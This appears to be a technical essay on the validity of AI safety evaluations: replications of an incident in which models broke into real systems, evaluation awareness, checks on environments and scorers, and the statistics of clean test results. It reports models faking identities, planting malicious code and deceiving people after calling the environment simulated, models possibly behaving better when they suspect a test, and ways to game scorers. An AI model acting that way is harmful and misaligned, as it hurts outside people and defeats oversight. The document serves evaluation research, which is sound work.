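Unspoken awareness is harder to measure because nobody can check the answer. If a model writes "this is probably a test", a person can read the sentence and check that the judge classified it correctly. To detect unspoken awareness, testers have to interpret the model's internal activity. One of Anthropic's tools translates that activity into a paragraph of text, which sometimes contains made-up details, and another gives only scores for single words. Anthropic places more weight on a result when both tools agree. But testers have no transcripts in which they know for certain whether the model was silently aware, so they can't calculate how often the tools miss awareness or report it when it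 isn't there.

### Anthropic's replication of its incident

After its models had broken into real systems during a hacking exercise, Anthropic built a simulated version to measure how often they would do something similar. The exercise was misconfigured, and its only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Another AI model simulated the internet and the people on it. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outside system.

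Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In about three quarters of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in its reasoning. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but called the people bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do harm when they did.

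The model's conclusion was correct, which makes the result difficult to apply to real use. For the newer models, the rate of harm is the product of two rates:

harm rate = share of runs called simulated × share of those runs with severe harm

Suppose a model calls the environment simulated in 60% of runs and does severe harm in half of those and in no other runs, so 30% of all runs involve severe harm. If it always recognised the real internet as real and otherwise behaved the same way, its rate there would be zero. If it mistook the real internet for a simulation just as often, the rate would still be 30%. Mythos 5 made this mistake in the original incident, so its statements about simulation are a poor excuse. The simulation can't show how often the newer models would make the same mistake.

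The 30% rate is also unlikely to be typical, even for difficult hacking exercises, because the AI model running the simulation actively tried to provoke misconduct. Anthropic does not know how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. Some messages supposedly from people may have read like a language model's writing, which would make the model's suspicion reasonable. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is better evidence than either rate, because all three faced the same kind of scenario, but this comparison still depends on how the simulation treated each model.

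Anthropic also had the newer models continue the original incidents from just before a harmful step, with the evidence from the real internet still in the transcript. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its malicious package, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself about 23% of the time. But in the incident with Anthropic's internal research model, Opus 5 went ahead almost every time. Each replay covered a single step and began with another model's actions, so the results don't show whether the newer models would have reached that point on their own.

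### Two explanations for the newer models' results

AISI ran a separate replication based on the incident in its own tests. Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Anthropic's replication: any severe harm | AISI's replication: attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | Not tested |
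| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |

The rates differ partly because AISI's column counts only the last stage of one kind of attack. Both replications make Mythos 5 look much worse than its successors, but neither shows steady improvement from one Claude model to the next. In Anthropic's version, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm more often than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

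Anthropic thinks changes to its training probably explain much of the improvement since Mythos 5. It tested its models on 12 scenarios that it had kept out of training and designed to provoke the same biased reasoning about evidence as in the incidents. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Early in reinforcement learning, Opus 5 had averaged about 4.4. Anthropic found that adding more environments that train good conduct reduced biased reasoning on these scenarios. This finding is its best evidence, because Anthropic changed the training and measured the result. But the scenarios were simulated too, so a model that had become better at recognising such tests might also have scored well. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

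AISI says it cannot confidently credit better alignment for the newer Claude models' results, because those models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. After reading transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think this suspicion partly explains why Opus 5.5 did so well when they replayed the original incident. The newer models may therefore have become less likely to dismiss a scene as simulated and more likely to suspect that someone was examining their conduct. Both changes would lower the measured rate of harm.

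XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organisations, but better training and recognition of the test could both have contributed. When explaining why they stopped, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which could reflect either good values or awareness of the test's purpose. GPT-5.5's zero offers limited reassurance, because that model mainly cited practical obstacles and might have attacked if doing so had been easier.

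An experiment that changes a model's awareness but keeps the task the same would be more informative. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. If Opus 5.5 still behaved well after researchers had suppressed its suspicion, that would be stronger evidence that its good behaviour came from training. In cheema's view, the Mythos 5.2 system card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes that model's behaviour, so readers can't tell from its 43% rate how far to adjust the safety results.

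### Building tests from real use

Testers can try to make a test look more like real work. Souly and colleagues started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents the user's messages and the results of another model's actions. The invented tools were often suspiciously convenient, so the researchers copied Claude Code's tools and instructions and tried the new version on tasks taken from AISI staff's real use of Claude Code.

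When models compared these test transcripts with real ones, most did no better than chance. The best, a preview of Opus 4.5, identified the test 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Sonnet 4.5 compared the old and new versions of the tool, it judged the new one less like a test 74% of the time.

The improvement was smaller in the tasks where it mattered most, those that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Models could still distinguish these transcripts from real work. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of these and related research scenarios when it could reason first, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1%. A realistic environment can't remove suspicion that comes from the task itself, since few models have had such an opportunity in real work. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion need not invalidate a test if the same task would raise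 it in real use. Neither they nor their human reviewers confirmed any sabotage, but they warn that a model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody will notice.

OpenAI starts from real conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which researchers remove identifying details from past conversations, keep the opening and have a new model write the next reply. In a study of GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of cases where its rate changed by at least half. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 54%. The models also showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates much closer to those in real use.

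OpenAI acknowledges that the method can find only behaviour common enough to appear in current use. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, 100,000 replays have about a 10% chance of including an example. A new capability may also create dangers that no past conversation contains. Testers therefore still need artificial scenarios for rare and serious harm, although a model can most easily recognise these as tests.

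Another problem is that developers usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. OpenAI has tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute. WildChat's users and requests may differ from those of the product under test, so an evaluator would have to check how closely they match.

### Realism against isolation

Conversations are easier to replay than actions. An agent's next step may depend on a file it has just changed or a server's reply to a new command, but a recording contains only the replies to commands already given. The tester must therefore connect the agent to a real system, build a working copy of one, or have another model invent the replies.

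AISI chose to run its hacking tests with internet access, and real people became targets. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), such access was standard in these tests at the time but no longer is.

When AISI investigated the incident, it used invented replies, and no model could reach anyone outside. This protected the public but made some results harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. AISI therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of its analysis of the original incident but kept it in the larger replication, where the 32% rate of attempted attacks may be higher than the rate on a real network.

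Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real, because some models have said the same in real use. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't show that a rate measured in simulation predicts the rate in real use. To make that prediction, testers need to compare simulations with real use, which they can do safely only for minor decisions, such as whether an agent obeys a warning before it edits a file. For an attack on a company's network, they would have to rely on working copies of real systems, sealed off from the internet and detailed enough that a model treats them as it would the originals.

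## How to check an environment before it is used

An environment can seem realistic to a model and still have impossible tasks, a faulty scorer or an open boundary. Developers can find many of these faults before the first real test by running cases whose correct results they already know, such as a perfect solution or an agent that does nothing. The table lists the steps in order for the airline's refund test.

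| Step | Expected result | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Write a specification and intended use | Two engineers predict the same score for the same conversation | Missing or contradictory rules |
| Check the configuration automatically | Every tool works, and the internet and the answers are out of reach | Open connections, exposed answers, broken tools |
| Run a reference solution | Pass | An impossible task or a scorer that rejects correct work |
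| Run do-nothing and random agents | Fail | Credit for no work or for guessing |
| Run altered solutions | Wrong ones fail and harmless variations pass | Missing or excessively strict checks |
| Tell an agent to cheat | No pass within a set budget | Ways to fool the scorer |
| Repeat the runs | The same verdict each time | Results that depend on chance |
| Have people try the task | Experienced staff pass | Unclear instructions, missing information |
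| Read transcripts of trial runs | Agents pass and fail for the intended reasons | Shortcuts, obstacles, leaked answers |
| Run positive controls | The test catches known misconduct | A test that cannot detect misconduct |
| Write a second scorer | Both scorers agree | Programming errors, ambiguous rules |
| Repeat the checks after every change | No unexplained change in any verdict | New faults |

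The checks that take the least effort mostly come first. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual programming benchmark, for example, runs automatic checks on every change, and human reviewers see only the tasks that pass.

### Specification and configuration

The refund test's specification already covers the customer's three requests, the refund tool, the database reset and the scorer. It also needs to state what the test is for and where its boundary lies, including what the agent must not be able to reach. Two engineers who did not build the test can then each predict the scores for the same ten imaginary conversations. If they disagree about the score for an agent that refuses the refund but gives the customer a $420 voucher, the specification has a gap.

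In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) recommends keeping task instructions short, because every added detail can create an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests miss. The advice is based on Bercovich's experience as a Terminal-Bench reviewer.

Next, a script compares the running environment with the specification. It requests a public web page and tries to open the answer file from every machine the agent might control. Both attempts should fail. The script also calls each tool, checks software versions and confirms that the database is back in its starting state. Such a script would have exposed the open connection behind Anthropic's break-ins.

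*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, checked its tools with 21,760 calls that used extreme values or values of the wrong type, which for the refund tool might include a negative amount. The tools handled all of them as intended. But a trial run with a model then revealed two error messages so unhelpful that the model kept repeating the same faulty call.

### Solutions with known scores

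The reference solution for the refund test looks up the booking, refuses the refund and offers the flight change. If it fails, either nobody can solve the task or the scorer rejects correct work. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 on their own machines. Twenty-two failed, ten gave no verdict and one environment could not be built. They treated these as problems with their own set-up, but on that set-up an agent's failure on those tasks would not have been evidence about the agent.

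A reference solution can pass even if the task is unfair. Its author knows the answer and may use information the agent never gets, such as a booking number that the customer doesn't mention. Bercovich therefore expects a solution to investigate the problem before fixing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also points out that a reference solution may not follow the routes an agent would find.

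An agent that does nothing should fail, but Zhang and colleagues found that one got full marks on 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench, more than two years after τ-bench appeared with the same weakness. Running an agent that acts at random shows how often guessing succeeds. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task whose answer is a single digit, so a guess has a 10% chance of passing, and an agent with five attempts would pass at least once 41% of the time.

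Altered solutions are a harder test of the scorer. It should reject a near-miss, which is a correct solution changed to include one error, such as a missing step. It should still accept an equivalent, which differs from the reference solution only in harmless ways.

| Altered solution to the refund test | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Refuses the refund but never offers the flight change | Fail |
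| Refuses the refund but gives a $420 voucher | Fail |
| Offers the flight change and writes "we can't give money back on this fare" | Pass |
| Looks up the booking twice, then follows the reference solution | Pass |

Zhang and colleagues generated such solutions automatically for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. For 89 tasks, the scorer classified every solution correctly. On another 33, it rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss, rejecting only 53% of near-misses on average. It never rejected an equivalent solution, so all the errors in this experiment made agents look better than they were.

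The set of altered solutions needs checking too. An engineer can delete one of the scorer's rules, such as the one that requires a flight-change offer, and run the set again. If no verdict changes, the set has no solution that tests that rule.

People still have to judge some of the results. Terminal-Bench's tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions, but 34 of these still met every requirement, in some cases because the alteration had removed only a printed message. The other ten revealed real gaps in the tests for six tasks.

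Zhu and colleagues found a larger error when they applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, the benchmark of software vulnerabilities. One kind of attack tests guesses about a database's contents by sending queries that make the database pause when a guess is right. The scorer checked for this attack only by searching the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where the database would never run it. This error overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points. Testing the scorer on a near-miss, in this case a query containing a SLEEP command that never runs, would have exposed the fault.

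In trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents consistently passed a task that required them to make a website contact a forbidden server, because they could contact the server themselves. When the developers fixed this flaw, success rates fell by 10%.

### Attacks on the scorer and repeated runs

Developers then tell an agent to pass the test without doing the task properly. In the refund test, the agent might change the flight for a fee of minus $420, which would pay the customer without using the refund tool. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using such an agent to filter out exploitable tasks. Bercovich automated a similar check for every task proposed to Terminal-Bench and cites an audit of five public benchmarks in which over 15% of the tasks were exploitable.

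Even if the attack fails, a stronger attacker might succeed. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest setting a budget, for example by treating an environment as secure if an agent can't compromise it for $10,000. Honest solutions should cost less than the budget, so that cheating is more expensive than doing the task. Developers also need to repeat the attack with newer models and after repairs, since the Berkeley researchers found new exploits in benchmarks they had just repaired.

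Scoring the same run again should give the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that the verdict changed on two of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks within three repeats. In MCP-Atlas, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, the judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given identical input twice.

Three repeats catch only frequent errors. If a scorer is wrong 10% of the time, the probability that three verdicts agree is

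0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73

so the check misses the fault nearly three times in four.

A correct solution's results can also vary from run to run. For one task, Bercovich trained a small language model 25 times and tested it on a standard analogy. The right word ranked anywhere from first to 40th among the model's answers, so a test that required a top-ten rank would have failed some correct solutions. In the refund test, the main source of variation is the simulated customer, which may fail to ask for the refund in some conversations. The airline should therefore run the reference solution against it many times.

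### Human attempts and transcripts

Staff who handle refunds should also try the task, using the agent's instructions and tools. If an experienced employee fails, the instructions are probably unclear or some information is missing. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, two people completed each of 108 tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, so this probably took roughly 350 hours in total.

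Transcripts of trial runs show why agents pass and fail. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, then used AI models to search some of the transcripts. They found that one airline agent's instructions contained tasks from the benchmark, so they discarded its results. Reading a few trial transcripts first might have saved the cost of that agent's runs. On three other benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles may not have caused all those failures, because agents sometimes recover from them.

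In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for τ-bench airline tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or scoring errors. Without these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent could be expected to solve five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

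Those figures imply that agents managed this on only 1.6% of the faulty tasks. Since the researchers began with tasks that agents failed, they may have removed some that were hard but not faulty. However, *SABER* had already reported many of the same errors, and Kirgis and colleagues learned this only after finishing their analysis.

The number of transcripts to read depends on how common a fault is and how often the reader notices it. If a fault appears in a share r of transcripts and the reader notices a share s of those cases, the number needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

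n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r·s)

To find a fault that appears in 5% of transcripts, Mohl and colleagues recommend having a person who notices 80% of cases read about 75 transcripts, or an AI that notices 50% of cases read about 120.

They then compared AI readers with human graders on real transcripts. The AI readers caught between 17% and 93% of cases, depending on the model and the fault. With a catch rate of 17%, the sample would have to be about 350 transcripts. The true rates may be lower, because the human graders could see the AI readers' verdicts and may have missed the same faults.

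AI reviewers also raise false alarms. They flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript for improper access to answers, because finding secrets is part of the task. Hamin and Edelman found it useful to start with oversensitive reviewers, check the flags by hand and then refine the reviewers' instructions.

### Positive controls

If a test finds no misconduct, either there was none or the test can't detect it. Developers can distinguish these two possibilities with positive controls, which are cases they know to be bad. They can plant faults in transcripts, for example by editing a refund conversation so that the agent hands over a $420 voucher. They can also train a model to misbehave and run it through the whole test.

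A planted transcript tests only the scorer or the reader, while a model trained to misbehave also tests whether the scenario gives misconduct a chance to appear. Suppose the airline trains a model to pay forbidden refunds whenever a customer mentions a death in the family. If the scripted customer never mentions one, the model will pass, and the airline will learn that its test can't detect this behaviour. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus likewise passed tests that gave it no reason or no way to cheat.

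If a test misses a share m of bad cases, the probability that it catches n independent cases in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If a test catches all 59 planted cases, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, because a test with a 5% miss rate would catch 59 in a row with a probability of only 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. If it misses one, the developers need 93 cases in total to support the same claim. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, they need 299 cases with no misses.

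The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and represent the misconduct in question. Fifty-nine copies of one voucher conversation with only the names changed are closer to one case than to 59. Even 59 different voucher conversations provide no evidence about forged emails. If the developers use a trained model, they should count only the runs in which it misbehaved.

Zhang and colleagues used an AI auditor to look for faults in scorers. They first tested it on one sound scorer and one with a planted fault, and it classified both correctly. But catching one planted fault is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%. The evidence for the faults they confirmed is stronger, because they demonstrated each one by running a solution against the real scorer.

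Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones, because the person who plants them often knows what the reader is looking for and tends to make the offence obvious. In a real run, a model may spread misconduct over hundreds of steps or give a plausible excuse for it. For example, a model's claims that the internet was simulated misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Planted break-ins without such claims would not have exposed this weakness.

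Mohl and colleagues created faults while developing their AI readers because natural ones were rare, but they measured accuracy only on natural cases. Developers who can't find enough natural cases can have someone who hasn't seen the reader's instructions plant faults that copy the details of past incidents.

### A second scorer and later changes

A programmer who has not seen the original scorer can write a second one from the specification and run both on the same transcripts. If the scores differ, one of the scorers is wrong or the specification is unclear. In the refund test, the scores might differ for an agent that pays the refund and then reverses it.

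In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results for τ-bench's airline tasks. On 41 tasks that involve the database, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than one built for the benchmark. But the scorer ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often sent a last message without formally ending the conversation. The scorer evaluated only 51% of that agent's runs, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures.

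When Liu applied the benchmark's rule to every run, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. In the refund test, the same fault would give a score of zero to an agent that refused correctly, offered the flight change and signed off.

The leaderboard's team had found the leaked tasks by reading transcripts but had not noticed this problem. Liu found it from published files without running any agents, and the team confirmed it within five weeks. Liu's first analysis also contained an error, because it overlooked 73 runs the scorer had judged. A disagreement between two scorers therefore doesn't show which one is right.

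Records of an agent's actions can be wrong. τ-bench's scorer replays the correct solution to work out the expected result. Liu found the scorer's actions listed among the agent's in 68% of 2,334 public records. Fifty-eight records showed the complete correct sequence even though the agent had used no tools. Developers should therefore label each action as the agent's or the scorer's before anyone relies on the records.

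Any change to an environment can introduce a new fault, so developers should rerun the known solutions and rescore saved transcripts after each change. When *AGIBenchmark*'s developers improved their error messages, they replayed all 72 trial runs to confirm that nothing else had changed, then reran the six affected tasks.

Liu found much larger effects in τ²-bench. One release changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and rescoring 800 old runs under the new criteria changed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. In another release, the rescoring program misread four files of telecom runs and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error.

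An environment can also change when nobody edits it. In Terminal-Bench's first version, a solution to a task involving YouTube could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots (Merrill and Shaw, 2025). Developers therefore need to rerun their checks on a schedule too. The airline should also rerun them whenever a provider updates the model that plays the customer.

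### What Terminal-Bench's review cost

Terminal-Bench's records give an idea of how much work such checks take. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) analyses the review of version 3, which covered 1,081 submissions.

| Type of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts by agents | 21,219 |
| Attempts to cheat | 4,668 |
| Reference solutions | 1,605 |
| Empty solutions | 1,309 |

Recorded spending on agents was $105,933, or about $166 for each of the 639 scored tasks. At that rate, 50 refund tasks would cost about $8,300, plus the reviewers' time.

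Extensive review does not remove every fault. Terminal-Bench's team put substantial work into verifying version 2.0, but later reported that nine tasks relied on outside software or websites that had changed. Another eight had too few computing resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. After the team corrected these and other faults, one agent's score improved by 12.1%. Scheduled reruns could have caught the outside changes, and repeated runs of the reference solutions could have caught some of the resource shortages. The scoring gaps that Zhang and colleagues found were in version 4.0, which had been through several more rounds of review.

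### Faults that these checks miss

The refund test could pass every step even if its customers were unrealistic, because most steps only compare the environment with its specification. The airline still has to compare the test with its records of real conversations.

Staff who try the task may notice that something is unrealistic, but their opinion is weaker evidence than those records. At the developers' request, ten people reviewed the tasks in *CoworkerBench* (2026), which simulates a company, and they judged the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews. This shows that the tasks are plausible, but not that an agent would behave the same way in a real company.

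The mix of customers matters as much as how each one behaves. In 13 of the 25 sound τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline with many insistent customers would see a large difference between the two models. Inspecting the code would not show how many such customers the test should include.

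Some other faults can survive all the checks. Two scorers written from the same mistaken specification will give the same wrong answer, and transcripts often don't reveal errors in the scorer. The reference solution, the do-nothing agent and the altered solutions can't show whether a model would recognise the test and change its behaviour, because they follow fixed instructions.

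## How much a clean result proves if the environment may be faulty

Known solutions and planted misconduct can expose many faults in an environment, but nobody can be sure that none remain. Suppose the airline runs its refund agent 1,000 times and sees no forbidden refund. How much that proves depends on the number of runs, the accuracy of the scorer, and the chance that the whole environment is invalid.

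### No harm in 1,000 runs

If an agent does harm with probability p in each of n independent runs, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no harm in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 runs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. Fifty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 6%. If the airline's agent handled a million refund requests, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 forbidden refunds.

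If the scorer catches only a share s of harmful acts, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful acts after n clean runs rises from 3/n to 3/(ns). With 1,000 runs and a scorer that catches 60%, the limit is 0.5%. The formula that corrects an observed rate for missed cases doesn't help here, because it leaves a rate of zero at zero.

Repeated runs of one script, like copies of one planted case, may not be independent. If the 1,000 runs are 20 scripts repeated 50 times each, and the agent always reacts to a script the same way, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14% of scripts.

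A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence, so it requires choosing a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results when no failures have been observed. For 1,000 clean runs, two common neutral priors give upper limits of 0.30% and 0.19% on the failure rate. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on all available information, which for an AI test should include what people know about faulty environments.

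The limit 3/(ns) also assumes that s is known. If s is zero, because the refund tool is broken or the scorer reads the wrong file, the limit is infinite however many runs there are.

### The chance that the whole environment is invalid

Suppose 10% of systems like the airline's are unsafe. A test in a valid environment catches 95% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. There is a 20% chance that the environment is invalid and passes every system.

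In this example, 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. In a sound environment, five of those pass, along with 855 of the 900 safe ones, so 0.6% of the systems that pass are unsafe. In the doubtful environment, 200 of the 1,000 systems face a test that can't fail them, so the 20 unsafe systems among them all pass. Four of the other 80 unsafe systems pass the valid test. That makes 24 unsafe and 864 safe systems that pass, so 2.7% of those that pass are unsafe.

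| Chance that the environment is invalid | Accuracy of a valid test | Chance that a system that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 95% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 100% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 95% | 1.1% |

Even a perfect test leaves a 2.2% chance that the system is unsafe, because it removes only the four errors of the valid test and leaves the other 20. If π is the share of unsafe systems and v the chance that the environment is invalid, no test can reduce the remaining risk below

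πv / (πv + 1 − π)

More runs can make the test more accurate, but they can't reduce v, the chance that the environment is invalid. The airline would do better to keep the imperfect test and cut v to 5%.

The 20% figure is only an illustration. Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments as faulty, but many faults affect some tasks and leave the rest usable. Assuming that an invalid environment passes every system is also pessimistic. If it passed half of all systems at random, a system that passed would have a 1.8% chance of being unsafe.

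Positive controls, which are known cases planted to see whether the environment catches them, can reduce v, the chance that the environment is invalid. If a valid environment catches 95% of planted cases and an invalid one catches half, five catches in a row reduce v from 20% to 1%. But if the cases are so crude that even an invalid environment would catch them all, five catches are no evidence that the environment is valid.

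### Why a very small risk estimate is hard to trust

The same reasoning applies to any calculation that a risk is small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's estimate holds only if its argument is sound. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and lowering the estimate further would hardly change the total.

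In the airline's case, A means that the environment is valid. After a pass, the chance that it is valid is about 77%, and the calculation is

0.77 × 0.6% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 2.7%

Most of the remaining risk comes from the second term.

Ord and colleagues give evidence that serious errors are common even in careful work. They cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, put the chance of one kind of catastrophe at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

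The collider had been running for five years when other researchers found a gap in the argument. The argument relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but nobody would have been alive to observe their destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

The problem is worse for smaller estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a mistake in the physics or the arithmetic is far greater than that.

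When a risk estimate is close to zero, almost any error means the true risk is higher. The objection that uncertainty could lower a risk as easily as raise it is therefore true only of moderate estimates. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that no argument could be good enough because some doubt always remains. They reply that independent arguments can reduce the doubt to an acceptable level. An analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider did this. Even if physicists were wrong that black holes evaporate, the survival of dense stars would still suggest that the Earth was safe.

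Critics also say the reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Defenders reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", that a big enough threat could justify any precaution, however unlikely the threat. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The same reply applies to test environments, since the chance that one is faulty is not tiny either.

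Ord and colleagues accept that their argument could be wrong. But even with a 90% chance that readers should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider. It is easier to estimate for an AI test, because an environment that passes every system provides no evidence, so the risk is the same as it was before the test. People may dispute the 10%, but earlier models' behaviour gives some basis for a figure.

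### Several passes with the same fault

Independent tests reduce doubt in the same way as independent arguments. Suppose a system passes tests in several environments, each with a 20% chance of being invalid. If the environments have the same builder or share code, one fault could invalidate them all. The table compares the chance that the system is unsafe if faults are independent with the chance if the environments are either all valid or all invalid.

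| Tests passed in a row | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 3.2% |
| 50 | Less than 0.001% | 7.8% |

If the same fault would affect every test, a second pass adds little evidence of safety, and further passes eventually make the system look less safe. A valid test wrongly fails a safe system 5% of the time, so a safe system would pass 50 valid tests in a row only about 8% of the time. An unbroken record that long therefore suggests that the tests would pass any system, and the chance that this one is unsafe rises back towards 10%.

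Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found this effect in a more detailed model of safety-critical software. In their model, an oracle (a scorer for software tests) may be wrong and pass everything. In one example, an expert begins 99.6% confident that the software fails less than once in 1,000 uses. After 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%. The expert had expected even good software to fail about seven times in that many tests, so the expert's estimate of the chance that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. This also strengthens the expert's suspicion that the software's specification is wrong.

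Littlewood and Wright searched for numbers that would produce this result, and they leave open whether real experts hold such beliefs. But the reasoning is sensible. If the airline's best staff wrongly pay one refund in 2,000 and the agent makes no such mistake in 18,000 runs, someone should check whether the scorer is missing errors.

Their model also shows how much shared faults matter when two kinds of evidence seem different. They combined 4,602 clean tests with a mathematical proof that the software matched its specification, and assumed a 20% chance that the specification was wrong. The remaining doubt was 0.02% if the oracle was still correct whenever the specification was wrong, but 9.8% if both were always wrong together.

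AI test environments are connected in similar ways. Several developers used environments from the same contractor, and τ²-bench inherited its predecessor's weakness of giving credit to an agent that does nothing. Environments from different builders can also share assumptions, such as that customers are polite.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a way to account for doubt about whether two methods of checking a claim are independent. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence in the claim and an analysis of the code gives 90%, leaving doubts of 5% and 10%. If the methods are independent, the doubts can be multiplied to give 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the engineers are only 90% sure of that independence, they multiply 99.5% by 90%, which lowers the confidence to about 89.5%.

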